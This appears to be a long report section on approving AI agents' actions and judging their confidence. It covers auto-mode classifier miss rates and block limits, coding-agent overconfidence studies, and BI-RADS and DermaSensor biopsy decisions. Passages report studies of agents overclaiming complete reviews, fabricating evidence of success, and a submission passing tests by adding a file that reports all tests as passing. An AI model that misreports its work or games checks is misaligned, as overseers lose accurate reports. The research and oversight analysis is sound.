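The rates differ mainly because the cases differ in how dangerous they look. A command to delete everything looks dangerous, while a command to cancel one job looks routine and is wrong only because the job belongs to a colleague. The classifier often can't detect this because it doesn't receive the output that would show who owns the job. The results fit this explanation, since auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 78% when it covered a broad group. Ji and colleagues caution that part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks.

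The benchmark is also strict about what counts as authorised. Some requests refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets rather than "my stale jobs", but the answer key treats other people's jobs as off limits. A reasonable assistant might misread such a request, although a careful one would ask before cancelling anything.

Neither 17% nor 81% is the miss rate a particular team should expect. A team whose agents mostly write code in the team's own repositories is probably closer to Anthropic's cases, while a team that lets agents manage shared servers may be closer to AmPermBench. The classifier has also changed since April, and its published rules now cover cluster commands that affect more than the resource the user named, which is close to what the benchmark tests. Before relying on either figure, a team could run a similar test on its own systems with made-up jobs and files.

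Auto mode made little difference to the overall results in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with permission checks turned off. With only one run per task, the four-task gap could easily be due to chance.

### Judging a command by its effects

A command can also do damage even when it is exactly what the user requested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed, and nothing in their wording showed the damage they would do. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other updated a database but also dropped three tables.

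The researchers ran each command in a sandbox first and gave the approver a short report of what had changed. The approver then blocked both commands, and the agent found a safe way to finish the task. In the wider tests, approval typically took just over three seconds, about as long as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

This looks promising for catching hidden damage, though two chosen cases aren't enough to tell how often it works. It also wouldn't have solved the problem of the colleague's job by itself, because a report that a job would disappear only helps an approver who knows whose job it is.

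### Repeated blocks and actions that always need approval

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user about the next action it would have blocked. Once the user approves one, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits. Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

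Limits like these are useful because an agent that keeps trying has several chances to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. In practice the attempts are probably not independent, since a classifier that flags a dangerous action once is likely to flag it again.

False alarms should rarely trigger the limits in ordinary coding. At a rate of 0.4%, three unrelated false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three. At the 32% rate found in AmPermBench, they would happen about once in 31 sets. Repeated blocks therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or that the classifier lacks information about the team's systems. Anthropic says missing information is the usual cause and advises administrators to list the servers and repositories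 they trust.

The fallback gives people the final decision on the most suspicious actions, but in Anthropic's experiment people approved 800 commands that the classifier would have blocked. People may pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several blocks than to their fiftieth routine one, but nobody has shown that they do. The limits also do nothing about harmful actions that the classifier misses, because an agent never triggers them if all its harmful actions get through.

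If no user is available, as in an automated overnight run, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and lets the agent carry on with other work.

A few actions need approval even when an allow rule covers them. In Claude Code, these include commands that would delete the whole file system, the user's home directory or the folder the agent is working in. In auto mode, a terminal session asks the user about such a command and refuses it if nobody responds within two minutes. Devin, by contrast, treats silence as approval of a plan by default. Refusal is the better default for a deletion that nobody can undo.

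Some tools require the user's consent every time they are used. When Codex requests control of a desktop application, that request also goes directly to the user, even if Auto-review is on.

The prompt that protects against catastrophic deletions covers the standard delete commands `rm` and `rmdir`, but it can miss unusual phrasings, and another program could delete the same files. Users who bypass permissions can also turn the prompt off. Anthropic therefore recommends also using a sandbox. A sandboxed command can still delete the agent's own working folder, so the team also needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

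## Coding agents: does stated confidence predict success?

A team could also ask a coding agent how likely its change is to work, then merge the changes it rates highly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tests whether such ratings are reliable. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects (107 lines across four files on average). GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success.

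Before the work began, this second copy could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the agent's progress at three checkpoints. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with a neutral prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs first. These final estimates matter most for approval because a team decides whether to merge after the work is done.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
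|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

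The AUROC figures are much less certain. GPT's 0.58 has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, so its estimates may be no better than chance at ranking successful patches above failed ones. Narrowing such an interval to about ±0.05 would take roughly 560 tasks at a 35% success rate. The study is strong evidence that these models overestimated their success, but it doesn't show whether their estimates rank patches weakly or not at all.

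For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than neutral reviews of the finished patch did, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one task about a web browser's dark-mode setting, the model first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing a plausible patch, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A patch that looks reasonable may distract the reviewer from what made the task hard.

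Asking several models doesn't make the predictions reliable either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Doubts during the work and the search for bugs

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly further on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

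GPT's estimates also fell, and its calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. The estimates became more accurate on average but no more useful for identifying failures. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Telling the reviewer to find bugs helped more. In a task for the Open Library website, the patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The neutral reviewer gave the patch, which failed, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out of the results.

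With a threshold of 70%, the neutral reviewers would have let through 72% of the failures, while the reviewers looking for bugs would have let through 45%. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, which is still cheap compared with a developer's time.

For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount (11 and 12 points), so subtracting a constant would have had a similar effect. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops for bad patches suggest that the search for bugs may have added information for these two models, although neither difference is statistically significant.

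### A 90% threshold after recalibration

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's neutral reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, but the scaled estimates still distinguish good patches from bad ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. Reporting 35% for every patch would have reduced the calibration error to zero without distinguishing between patches at all. If the scores for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, about 95% of the calibrated estimates must lie between 23% and 48%. A patch would need a score ten standard deviations above that of the average bad patch to receive an estimate of 90%.

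A threshold of 90% would therefore send almost every patch to a reviewer. That would be right, because the estimates never justify that much confidence, but it would leave the agent with no autonomy.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* with a different kind of score, estimated from the token probabilities of a substitute model. They used SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, and agents solved 73% of the selected tasks. The confidence scores averaged 69% and had a calibration error of only 0.10, but their AUROC was 0.47, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

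The difficulty of the work affects how many patches clear a threshold as much as discrimination does. With an AUROC of 0.85, and again assuming bell curves, about 4% of patches would clear a 90% threshold at a success rate of 35%, and about 36% would at a success rate of 73%. A team that wants its agent to have more autonomy may achieve this better by giving it easier work than by improving its estimates.

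Adjusting confidence scores with one curve for all patches may also be too coarse for code. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes ordinary Platt scaling, which uses a single curve, as unreliable for tasks such as program repair, where a few local edits often decide whether a patch is correct. It proposes scaling fine-grained scores locally instead.

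### Broken benchmark tasks

In an audit published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the two usual defects in coding benchmarks: tests that check details missing from the instructions, and tests that reject valid solutions. Both can make an agent look more overconfident than it is, like the faulty airline tasks in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

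Suppose no patch could pass on 30 of the 100 tasks, and the reviewer's estimates averaged the same on those tasks as on the rest. GPT would have solved 35 of the other 70, or 50%, and its average estimate of 73% would still be 23 points too high. The gap would be about 22 points for Claude and 46 for Gemini.

At best, if every patch rejected on a broken task was actually correct, GPT's true success rate would be 65% and Claude's 57%, close to their average estimates, but Gemini's would still be 25 points below its own. This is unlikely, because the agents would have to be perfect on the broken tasks and much worse on the others. Some tests may also have passed bad patches, which would make the agents look less overconfident than they are.

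Broken tasks explain less of why stated confidence is weak at distinguishing successes from failures. If half of the patches rejected on broken tasks were correct, GPT's overall AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to only about 0.60 on the sound tasks.

### Newer models

Models released since then still misjudge their work, but not always in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then rate their own work from 0 to 100. It compared these ratings with scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

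Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But on one difficult program it gave itself around 70 when its score was below 15, so it may have underrated itself elsewhere only because most of the tasks were easy for it. The experiments were preliminary, and these ratings estimate the quality of the work, not the probability that a patch is correct.

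Smaller models overestimate their chance of success more. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate this chance before they began tasks in a computer terminal. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 and 15 points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 and 41 points too high.

Zeng and colleagues tested nine recent models on long projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own code. They examined what the agents reported when the agents stopped, but didn't ask them for confidence percentages. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the step failed hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. A clean report therefore added little information on average.

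The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5's steps failed 43% of the time overall and 26% of the time when it gave a clean report. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%. Opus 5.5's reports are informative enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but if a team merged every step with a clean report, about one in four of those steps would be faulty.

Agents may also misreport what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents to review a set of files. In 68% of runs the agent didn't read them all, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't say the review was incomplete. About 55% of all runs were therefore misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

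*Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs by command-line agents. The fabrication began when the agent could no longer recover, which is when an overseer would most need an honest report.

### Predictions from past outcomes and separate claims

Many failures are caused by the task rather than by chance. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 attempted 50 tasks five times each and submitted a patch every time. All five patches were wrong on 19 of the tasks, which account for 95 of its roughly 140 failures. Rerunning the agent to check that it still produced a patch would have caught none of these 95.

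If failures are this repeatable, the outcomes of earlier tasks should help predict new ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence by retrieving an agent's past runs. The method's AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was between 0.78 and 0.85, depending on the model. A simpler predictor trained on features of the patch, such as its size and the number of files changed, reached 0.60 to 0.81. Even with these crude features, it could rank patches better than most of the stated estimates in the table above.

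*EET* (2026) reports more favourable results for stated confidence. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored patches on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent and model, patches scored above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, while those scored below 40 passed 9% to 14% of the time. The system also draws on experience from earlier tasks, which may partly explain these results. The scores could be very useful for finding bad patches, but patches scored above 90 often had less than a 90% chance of passing.

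Another approach, proposed by King and colleagues, has a separate model split the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims, such as that the reported bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The model attaches evidence from the run to each claim, estimates the probability that each is true, and multiplies the probabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the calibration error of the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B from 0.18 to 0.09, at a cost of a few cents per run.

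But its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Part of the better calibration may come from multiplying the claims' probabilities, since eight claims at 96% each give an overall estimate of 72%, close to the benchmark's success rate. The list of claims could still help a reviewer, who can check the claim with the lowest confidence first.

### Training agents to predict failure

Developers could also train agents to give better estimates. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* added a penalty for inaccurate confidence, but for single answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded.

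*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the idea to longer tasks. The agent makes several attempts at a task and, at every step, states the probability that the attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the Brier score measures how far each estimate was from the outcome. In a text-based household simulation, this method cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

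In a separate experiment with recorded runs from three environments, training raised the AUROC from around 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, step number and output length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, because long runs tend to fail. In live training, where Hathidara could examine the first few steps separately, the AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In coding, this could help a team more with deciding what to delegate than with choosing which of two patches for the same bug to merge. Hathidara used small models in text games and simulated shopping, so the method's value for code is untested.

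### Using the estimates on a team's own code

A team can check whether its agent's confidence estimates predict success by logging each estimate with the prompt that produced it and comparing the estimates with later outcomes. Hidden tests are the quickest way to do this. In one project described by Zeng and colleagues, an agent's page-layout engine passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests.

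Tests that the agent writes are weaker evidence, because they can repeat its misunderstandings. One agent reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, although the specification in its workspace required the original order. The team should also run the hidden tests where the agent can't alter them. While developing their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that a submission could pass by adding a file that reported every test as successful.

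Reverts and later defects reveal problems that the tests miss, but they take longer to appear, and developers may revert a sound change because plans have changed. The team should therefore count only reverts made because of a fault and bugs traced to the change. It should compare the confidence estimates with these outcomes separately from the test results.

Rewolinski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex repeatedly on each of eleven data sets, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an extra irrelevant column. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were. When work has no tests, running the agent several times is therefore a better check than asking how sure it is, although an agent can be consistently wrong.

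Until the log shows otherwise, the approval rule should depend on things the team can check for itself. For example, it might approve a change that passes the hidden tests, touches no more than two files and 50 lines, and is easy to revert. Database migrations and permission changes would always wait for human approval. Jarmak recommends a similar division, in which an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark it as complete.

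The log can also show whether those limits are sensible. If a change needs a 95% chance of success to go ahead without approval, about 60 small changes in a row without a failure would be reasonable evidence that small changes meet that standard. When tasks depend on each other, the result of the previous step is also worth including. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. A failed step should therefore stop the chain, however confident the agent is about the next one.

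Each new model version needs a new comparison between its ratings and its actual results. A team that had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's ratings would have made Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same, since a rating of 86 for nearly perfect work would become 66.

If an agent's confidence estimates are informative, the safest way to use them is to decide which patches to review first. Suppose a team has 100 patches, 65 of them faulty, and time to review 30. Reviewing 30 at random would find about 20 faulty patches. Reviewing the 30 with the lowest estimates would find about 22 if the estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, and about 27 if it is 0.80, assuming the estimates for faulty and correct patches each follow a bell curve. The team should also keep auditing a few of the highest-rated patches at random.

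## Biopsy recommendations: acting on a small probability of cancer

A coding agent that gives its patch a 73% chance of success should usually wait for review, but a medical system that gives a lesion a 73% chance of being cancer is well above the probability at which doctors recommend biopsy. In breast imaging, that threshold is about 2%.

That line comes from BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images. The bands below are from the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), part of the current edition.

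| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended management |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 (probably benign) | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A (low suspicion) | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B (moderate suspicion) | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C (high suspicion) | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
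| 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) | 95% or more | Biopsy |

A reported cancer probability of 0.73 falls in category 4C and is more than 36 times the 2% threshold for recommending a biopsy, even though it is 17 points below 0.90. Leaving the lesion alone requires at least a 98% chance that it is benign. At 0.73, that chance is only 27%.

By the break-even formula, a threshold of 2% means that missing a cancer counts as much as 49 unneeded biopsies (0.98/0.02). The bands imply this ratio, but the form doesn't state it. Missing a cancer here usually means finding it late, which is less bad than never finding it, because the alternative to biopsy is usually another scan in six months. For the ovarian tumours in the first section, where the choice was between two kinds of surgery, the threshold was 10% and the ratio only 9.

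A doctor would biopsy a lesion whether its chance of being cancer was 3% or 73%, but the difference matters a great deal after a benign result. Suppose a needle biopsy misses 2% of cancers and never mistakes benign tissue for cancer. After a benign result, a lesion that started at 3% has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being cancer. One that started at 73% still has a 5% chance, which is above the biopsy threshold, so the doctor has good reason to repeat the biopsy or remove the lesion.

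A BI-RADS category is a kind of confidence report by a radiologist, and researchers have compared it with outcomes. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of breast MRI in which 2.5% to 14.2% of biopsies recommended for category 4A found cancer, compared with 21.4% to 41.2% for 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% for 4C. The highest 4A figure is above that category's 10% limit, but this would not have changed anyone's care, since every category 4 lesion should have a biopsy.

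### What a skin-lesion device shows the doctor

The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised a handheld device called DermaSensor in January of that year. It helps doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The doctor touches the lesion with a fibre-optic tip, which shines white light on it and collects the light that scatters back. An algorithm analyses this light at 47 wavelengths, and the device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". If the result is "Investigate Further", it also displays a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles signals from cancers.

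In the main study, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors scanned each lesion without seeing the scan result, and every lesion was then biopsied. The biopsies found 224 cancers, including 19 highly atypical moles that the study counted as cancers.

| Device output | Lesions | Cancers | Share that were cancer |
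|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 1–2 | 415 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Investigate Further, score 3–5 | 412 | 41 | 10.0% |
| Investigate Further, score 6–8 | 322 | 84 | 26.1% |
| Investigate Further, score 9 | 77 | 31 | 40.3% |
| Investigate Further, score 10 | 62 | 38 | 61.3% |

The score is not a probability of cancer. Of the lesions that scored 7, 28% were cancerous, and fewer than 73% of those with the top score were. Higher scores broadly correspond to greater risks of malignancy, as a DermaSensor (2026) brochure says, but not at the bottom of the scale, where lesions that scored 2 were cancerous 3.3% of the time, no more often than those marked "Monitor".

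The scores also vary from one scan to the next. In a separate study of 64 lesions, a second scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time for scores of 1 to 8, and 62.5% of the time for a score of 10. The second scan repeated an "Investigate Further" result about 95% of the time, but a "Monitor" result only 46% of the time. The FDA considered this variability acceptable given the clinical results, and the device's labelling reports it.

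### Counting missed cancers against unneeded referrals

The device flagged 214 of the 224 cancers, a miss rate of 4.5%, while the doctors' own judgement missed 17%. But it also flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 harmless lesions. Its false alarm rate was therefore 79%, compared with 46% for the doctors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms a cancer is worth, which decision-curve analysis makes explicit. It uses a measure called net benefit:

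net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of cancers sent for further care, FP is the number of harmless lesions sent, n is the number of lesions, and t is the threshold. The last factor is the penalty for each harmless lesion sent, which is 1/49 at a threshold of 2% and 1/9 at 10%. The table scales the study's results to 1,000 lesions, 142 of them cancers, and gives net benefit per 1,000.

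| Policy | Cancers referred | Harmless lesions referred | Net benefit at 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer every suspicious lesion | 142 | 858 | 124 | 97 | 47 |
| Follow the doctor's judgement | 118 | 393 | 110 | 97 | 74 |
| Follow the device | 136 | 680 | 122 | 100 | 60 |

A net benefit of 122 is worth as much as referring 122 patients with cancer and nobody else. A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of plausible thresholds, so a clinic can look up the value at its own threshold.

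At a 2% threshold, the best policy is to ignore the device and refer every suspicious lesion. Relying on "Monitor" results would avoid 281 unneeded referrals in the full study but miss ten cancers. That is about 28 referrals avoided for each missed cancer, and a 2% threshold requires at least 49. The device does better than referring everyone only if the threshold is above 3.4%, the share of "Monitor" lesions that were cancer. Above about 5.8%, the doctors' own judgement does better than the device, because the harm from the device's extra referrals outweighs the benefit of finding the extra cancers.

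The 2% threshold applies to breast biopsies, and nobody has shown that it suits skin referrals. A lower threshold might make sense for referrals because visiting a dermatologist is less unpleasant than having a biopsy. But where patients wait months for an appointment, each unneeded referral delays someone else, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. So the device seems most useful where there are too few dermatologists for referring everyone to be practical.

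Net benefit in this form also treats all cancers alike. The device missed ten cancers, including five of the study's 29 melanomas. Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers it checks for, and giving missed melanomas extra weight would make "Monitor" look even worse.

### Doctors who see the device's result

DermaSensor is meant to inform a doctor's decision, so its effect on that decision matters as well as how it compares with the doctor. In the first of three studies of this effect, 108 doctors looked at images of 50 lesions, half of them cancers, once with the device's result and once without. With the result, their miss rate fell from 18% to 8.6%, but their false alarm rate rose from 56% to 68%.

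If 14% of lesions were cancers, as in the main study, doctors using the device would refer about 13 more cancers and about 101 more harmless lesions per 1,000 lesions. The extra referrals are worthwhile if finding one more cancer justifies about eight unneeded referrals, which most doctors would surely accept. But if the threshold for referral were a cancer probability below about 4%, referring every suspicious lesion would still be better than having doctors use the device.

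In the second study, 77 doctors made a decision, saw the device's result and could then change their minds. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, they corrected 248 decisions not to refer a cancer and dropped 49 correct referrals. The FDA took this five-to-one ratio as evidence of overall benefit. The ratio leaves out harmless lesions, for which the false alarm rate rose from 54% to 65%. The 49 dropped referrals also suggest automation bias, since the doctors had been right before they saw the device's result.

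The doctors in these studies judged images without examining a patient, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care. In a clinic, a doctor might rely on the device less, or might rely on it more on a busy day.

### Who approves the biopsy

DermaSensor has zero autonomy by this report's definition, because it doesn't order anything. The primary care doctor decides whether to refer the patient, the dermatologist decides whether to recommend a biopsy, and the patient decides whether to have one. In breast imaging, a radiologist makes the recommendation.

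The software can still, in practice, decide whether a patient has a biopsy when it reports a low risk. If it wrongly calls a lesion suspicious, the patient has a biopsy and a pathologist corrects the mistake. If it wrongly calls a lesion harmless and the doctor agrees, the lesion may not be checked again for months. A hospital that wants to guard against the worst errors should therefore concentrate its human review on the lesions the software rates as low risk, although these look the least urgent.

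The FDA's rules depend mainly on what the software analyses. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, explains when software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments that measure the body.
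2. It works with medical information, such as test results, doctors' reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads a mammogram or the light from a skin lesion fails the first condition, so it remains a device even if it explains its reasoning well. A program that works from the radiologist's written findings may be exempt. The FDA treats a report of a category 4 lesion as medical information, and gives the example of a program that uses family history, earlier results and a genetic test to recommend considering more frequent mammograms. The guidance also relaxes the rules for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software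 meets the other conditions. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that none of this changes much for software that reads images (*LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It should include the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that professionals can judge whether the software suits their patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because professionals wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Most biopsy decisions allow time for that review.

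These are sensible things to ask of any biopsy tool, including those regulated as devices. But the list doesn't mention calibration by name, so a doctor could have all this information and still not know whether about 1.5% of patients with a reported risk of 1.5% actually have cancer.

### A model that halves the risk

Suppose a model's estimate is half the true risk for every breast lesion, and a hospital recommends biopsy when the estimate is above 2%. The hospital would still recommend biopsy for a lesion with a true risk of 73%, because the estimate would be 36.5%. But a lesion with a true risk of 3% would have an estimate of 1.5%, so the hospital would recommend six-month follow-up instead. For 1,000 lesions, the results might be as follows.

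| Lesions | True risk | Reported risk | Cancers predicted | Actual cancers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 0.5% | 3 | 6 | Follow-up, correctly |
| 200 | 3% | 1.5% | 3 | 6 | Follow-up instead of biopsy |
| 200 | 20% | 10% | 20 | 40 | Biopsy, correctly |

Six patients with cancer wait for months when they should have had a biopsy. As in the ovarian tumour example, the AUROC does not show this problem.

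The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, or O/E, which divides the number of cancers found by the number the model predicted. A well-calibrated model has a ratio close to 1. Here the ratio is 52/26, or 2, so the model predicted half as many cancers as were found.

A ratio of 1 isn't enough, though, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose another model reports 1.5% for 800 lesions with a true risk of 3%, and 20% for 200 lesions with a true risk of 14%. It predicts 52 cancers, which matches the actual number, but it sends all 800 lower-risk lesions to follow-up, including 24 that are cancers.

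The calibration slope can reveal this. An analyst converts each reported risk into log-odds and uses logistic regression to estimate how steeply the log-odds of cancer rise with the reported log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. The second model's slope is about 0.6 because its low figures are too low and its high ones too high. The first model, which halves every risk, has a slope of about 1.04 and would pass a check of the slope alone. A hospital therefore needs both measures. A plot of observed against reported risk near 2% would also help, because errors in that range change what happens to the patient.

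### Lesions without a biopsy

In ordinary practice, the verification bias described earlier affects all these checks, because only biopsied lesions have a pathology result. Whether those lesions reveal an error depends on which risks the model gets wrong. If it halves every risk, the error is visible, because the biopsied lesions contain 40 cancers where the model predicted 20. If it halves the risk only for lesions at 3%, the biopsied lesions contain as many cancers as the model predicted, a ratio of 1, and all the harm is among patients who had no biopsy.

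Follow-up can fill the gap, but slowly. Among the 200 lesions reported at 1.5%, the model predicts three cancers, and six eventually appear. Even if the model were correct, six or more would appear by chance about one time in twelve, so 200 lesions aren't enough to show that it is wrong. With 800 lesions and the same rates, 24 cancers would appear where the model predicted 12, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

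Counting lesions as benign when patients don't come back makes the model look better than it is. If a fifth of patients are lost this way, a true ratio of 1.25 appears to be 1. The hospital should leave these patients out of the count or trace them through other hospitals and cancer registries. It should also wait long enough for slow-growing cancers to show.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) adds this kind of follow-up to radiologists' basic audit, which now includes the outcomes of lesions first placed in category 3. These lesions fall just below the biopsy threshold, so a hospital that adopts a model could use the same records to check the model's low-risk reports.

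Biopsied lesions can also be unrepresentative in other ways. During tuning, DermaSensor's algorithm correctly cleared 21% of the harmless lesions that doctors had biopsied and an estimated 33% of the lesions they had chosen not to biopsy. This difference makes sense because doctors tend to biopsy the harmless lesions that look most like cancer. The main study avoided the problem within its own group by requiring a biopsy of every lesion, which is acceptable when a doctor already suspects cancer in each one but hard to justify for lesions that look plainly benign.

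### Different hospitals and patients

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated at a particular hospital. If it predicts 40 cancers at each of two hospitals, and one finds 20 and the other 60, the combined ratio of predicted to observed cancers is 1, but the risks reported to patients at the second hospital are a third too low on average. This usually happens because one hospital sees sicker patients, but differences in scanners and local referral habits can also contribute.

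Age similarly affects what DermaSensor's results mean. Among lesions marked "Investigate Further" in the main study, 6% were cancer for patients in their forties and 38% for patients in their eighties. The device displays the same words in both cases, so the doctor has to adjust for age. The FDA warns in its summary that the cancer rates for each score apply only to the study, because cancer may be more or less common among lesions that doctors assess elsewhere.

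Small subgroups are the hardest to check. About 97% of the study's participants were white. Patients with the three darkest of six skin types had twelve melanomas, of which the device flagged ten and the doctors eight. The FDA thought this suggested a margin of safety, but ten out of twelve is compatible with a true detection rate from about 52% to 98%. The device's labelling advises doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when referring these patients with pigmented lesions.

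### Correcting the model or withdrawing it

If a model always reports half the true risk, the hospital can either double the reported figures or keep them and lower its biopsy threshold from 2% to 1%. Either way, the hospital recommends biopsy for a lesion with a true risk of 3%, which the model reports as 1.5%. Doubling is safer if anyone else reads the figure, because a patient told that her risk is 1.5% would reasonably wonder why she needs a biopsy.

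Platt scaling, the two-number adjustment described earlier, can correct the model with a ratio of 1 and a slope of 0.6 because it can raise the low estimates and lower the high ones. Doubling every estimate would raise the 1.5% estimates to the correct 3%, but it would also raise 20% to 40% for lesions whose true risk is 14%.

Recalibrating a model locally requires many cancer cases, which a small clinic may not have. If a model predicts ten cancers and the clinic finds ten, the true ratio of actual to predicted cancers could still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. Such a clinic would do better to pool its results with those of similar clinics than to adjust the model to its own. A product that shows a category or a score may not provide a probability to adjust, but the clinic can still change how it acts on the result. For example, it could refer patients with strongly suspicious lesions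 even when DermaSensor shows "Monitor".

BI-RADS is an example of recalibration without software. Earlier editions generally placed a single widened milk duct in category 4A, which meant a biopsy. Minichetti and colleagues explain that later studies found a low likelihood of cancer when the patient has no symptoms and the image shows nothing else suspicious, so radiologists may now classify the finding as benign. This change lowered the risk assigned to the finding without changing the 2% threshold.

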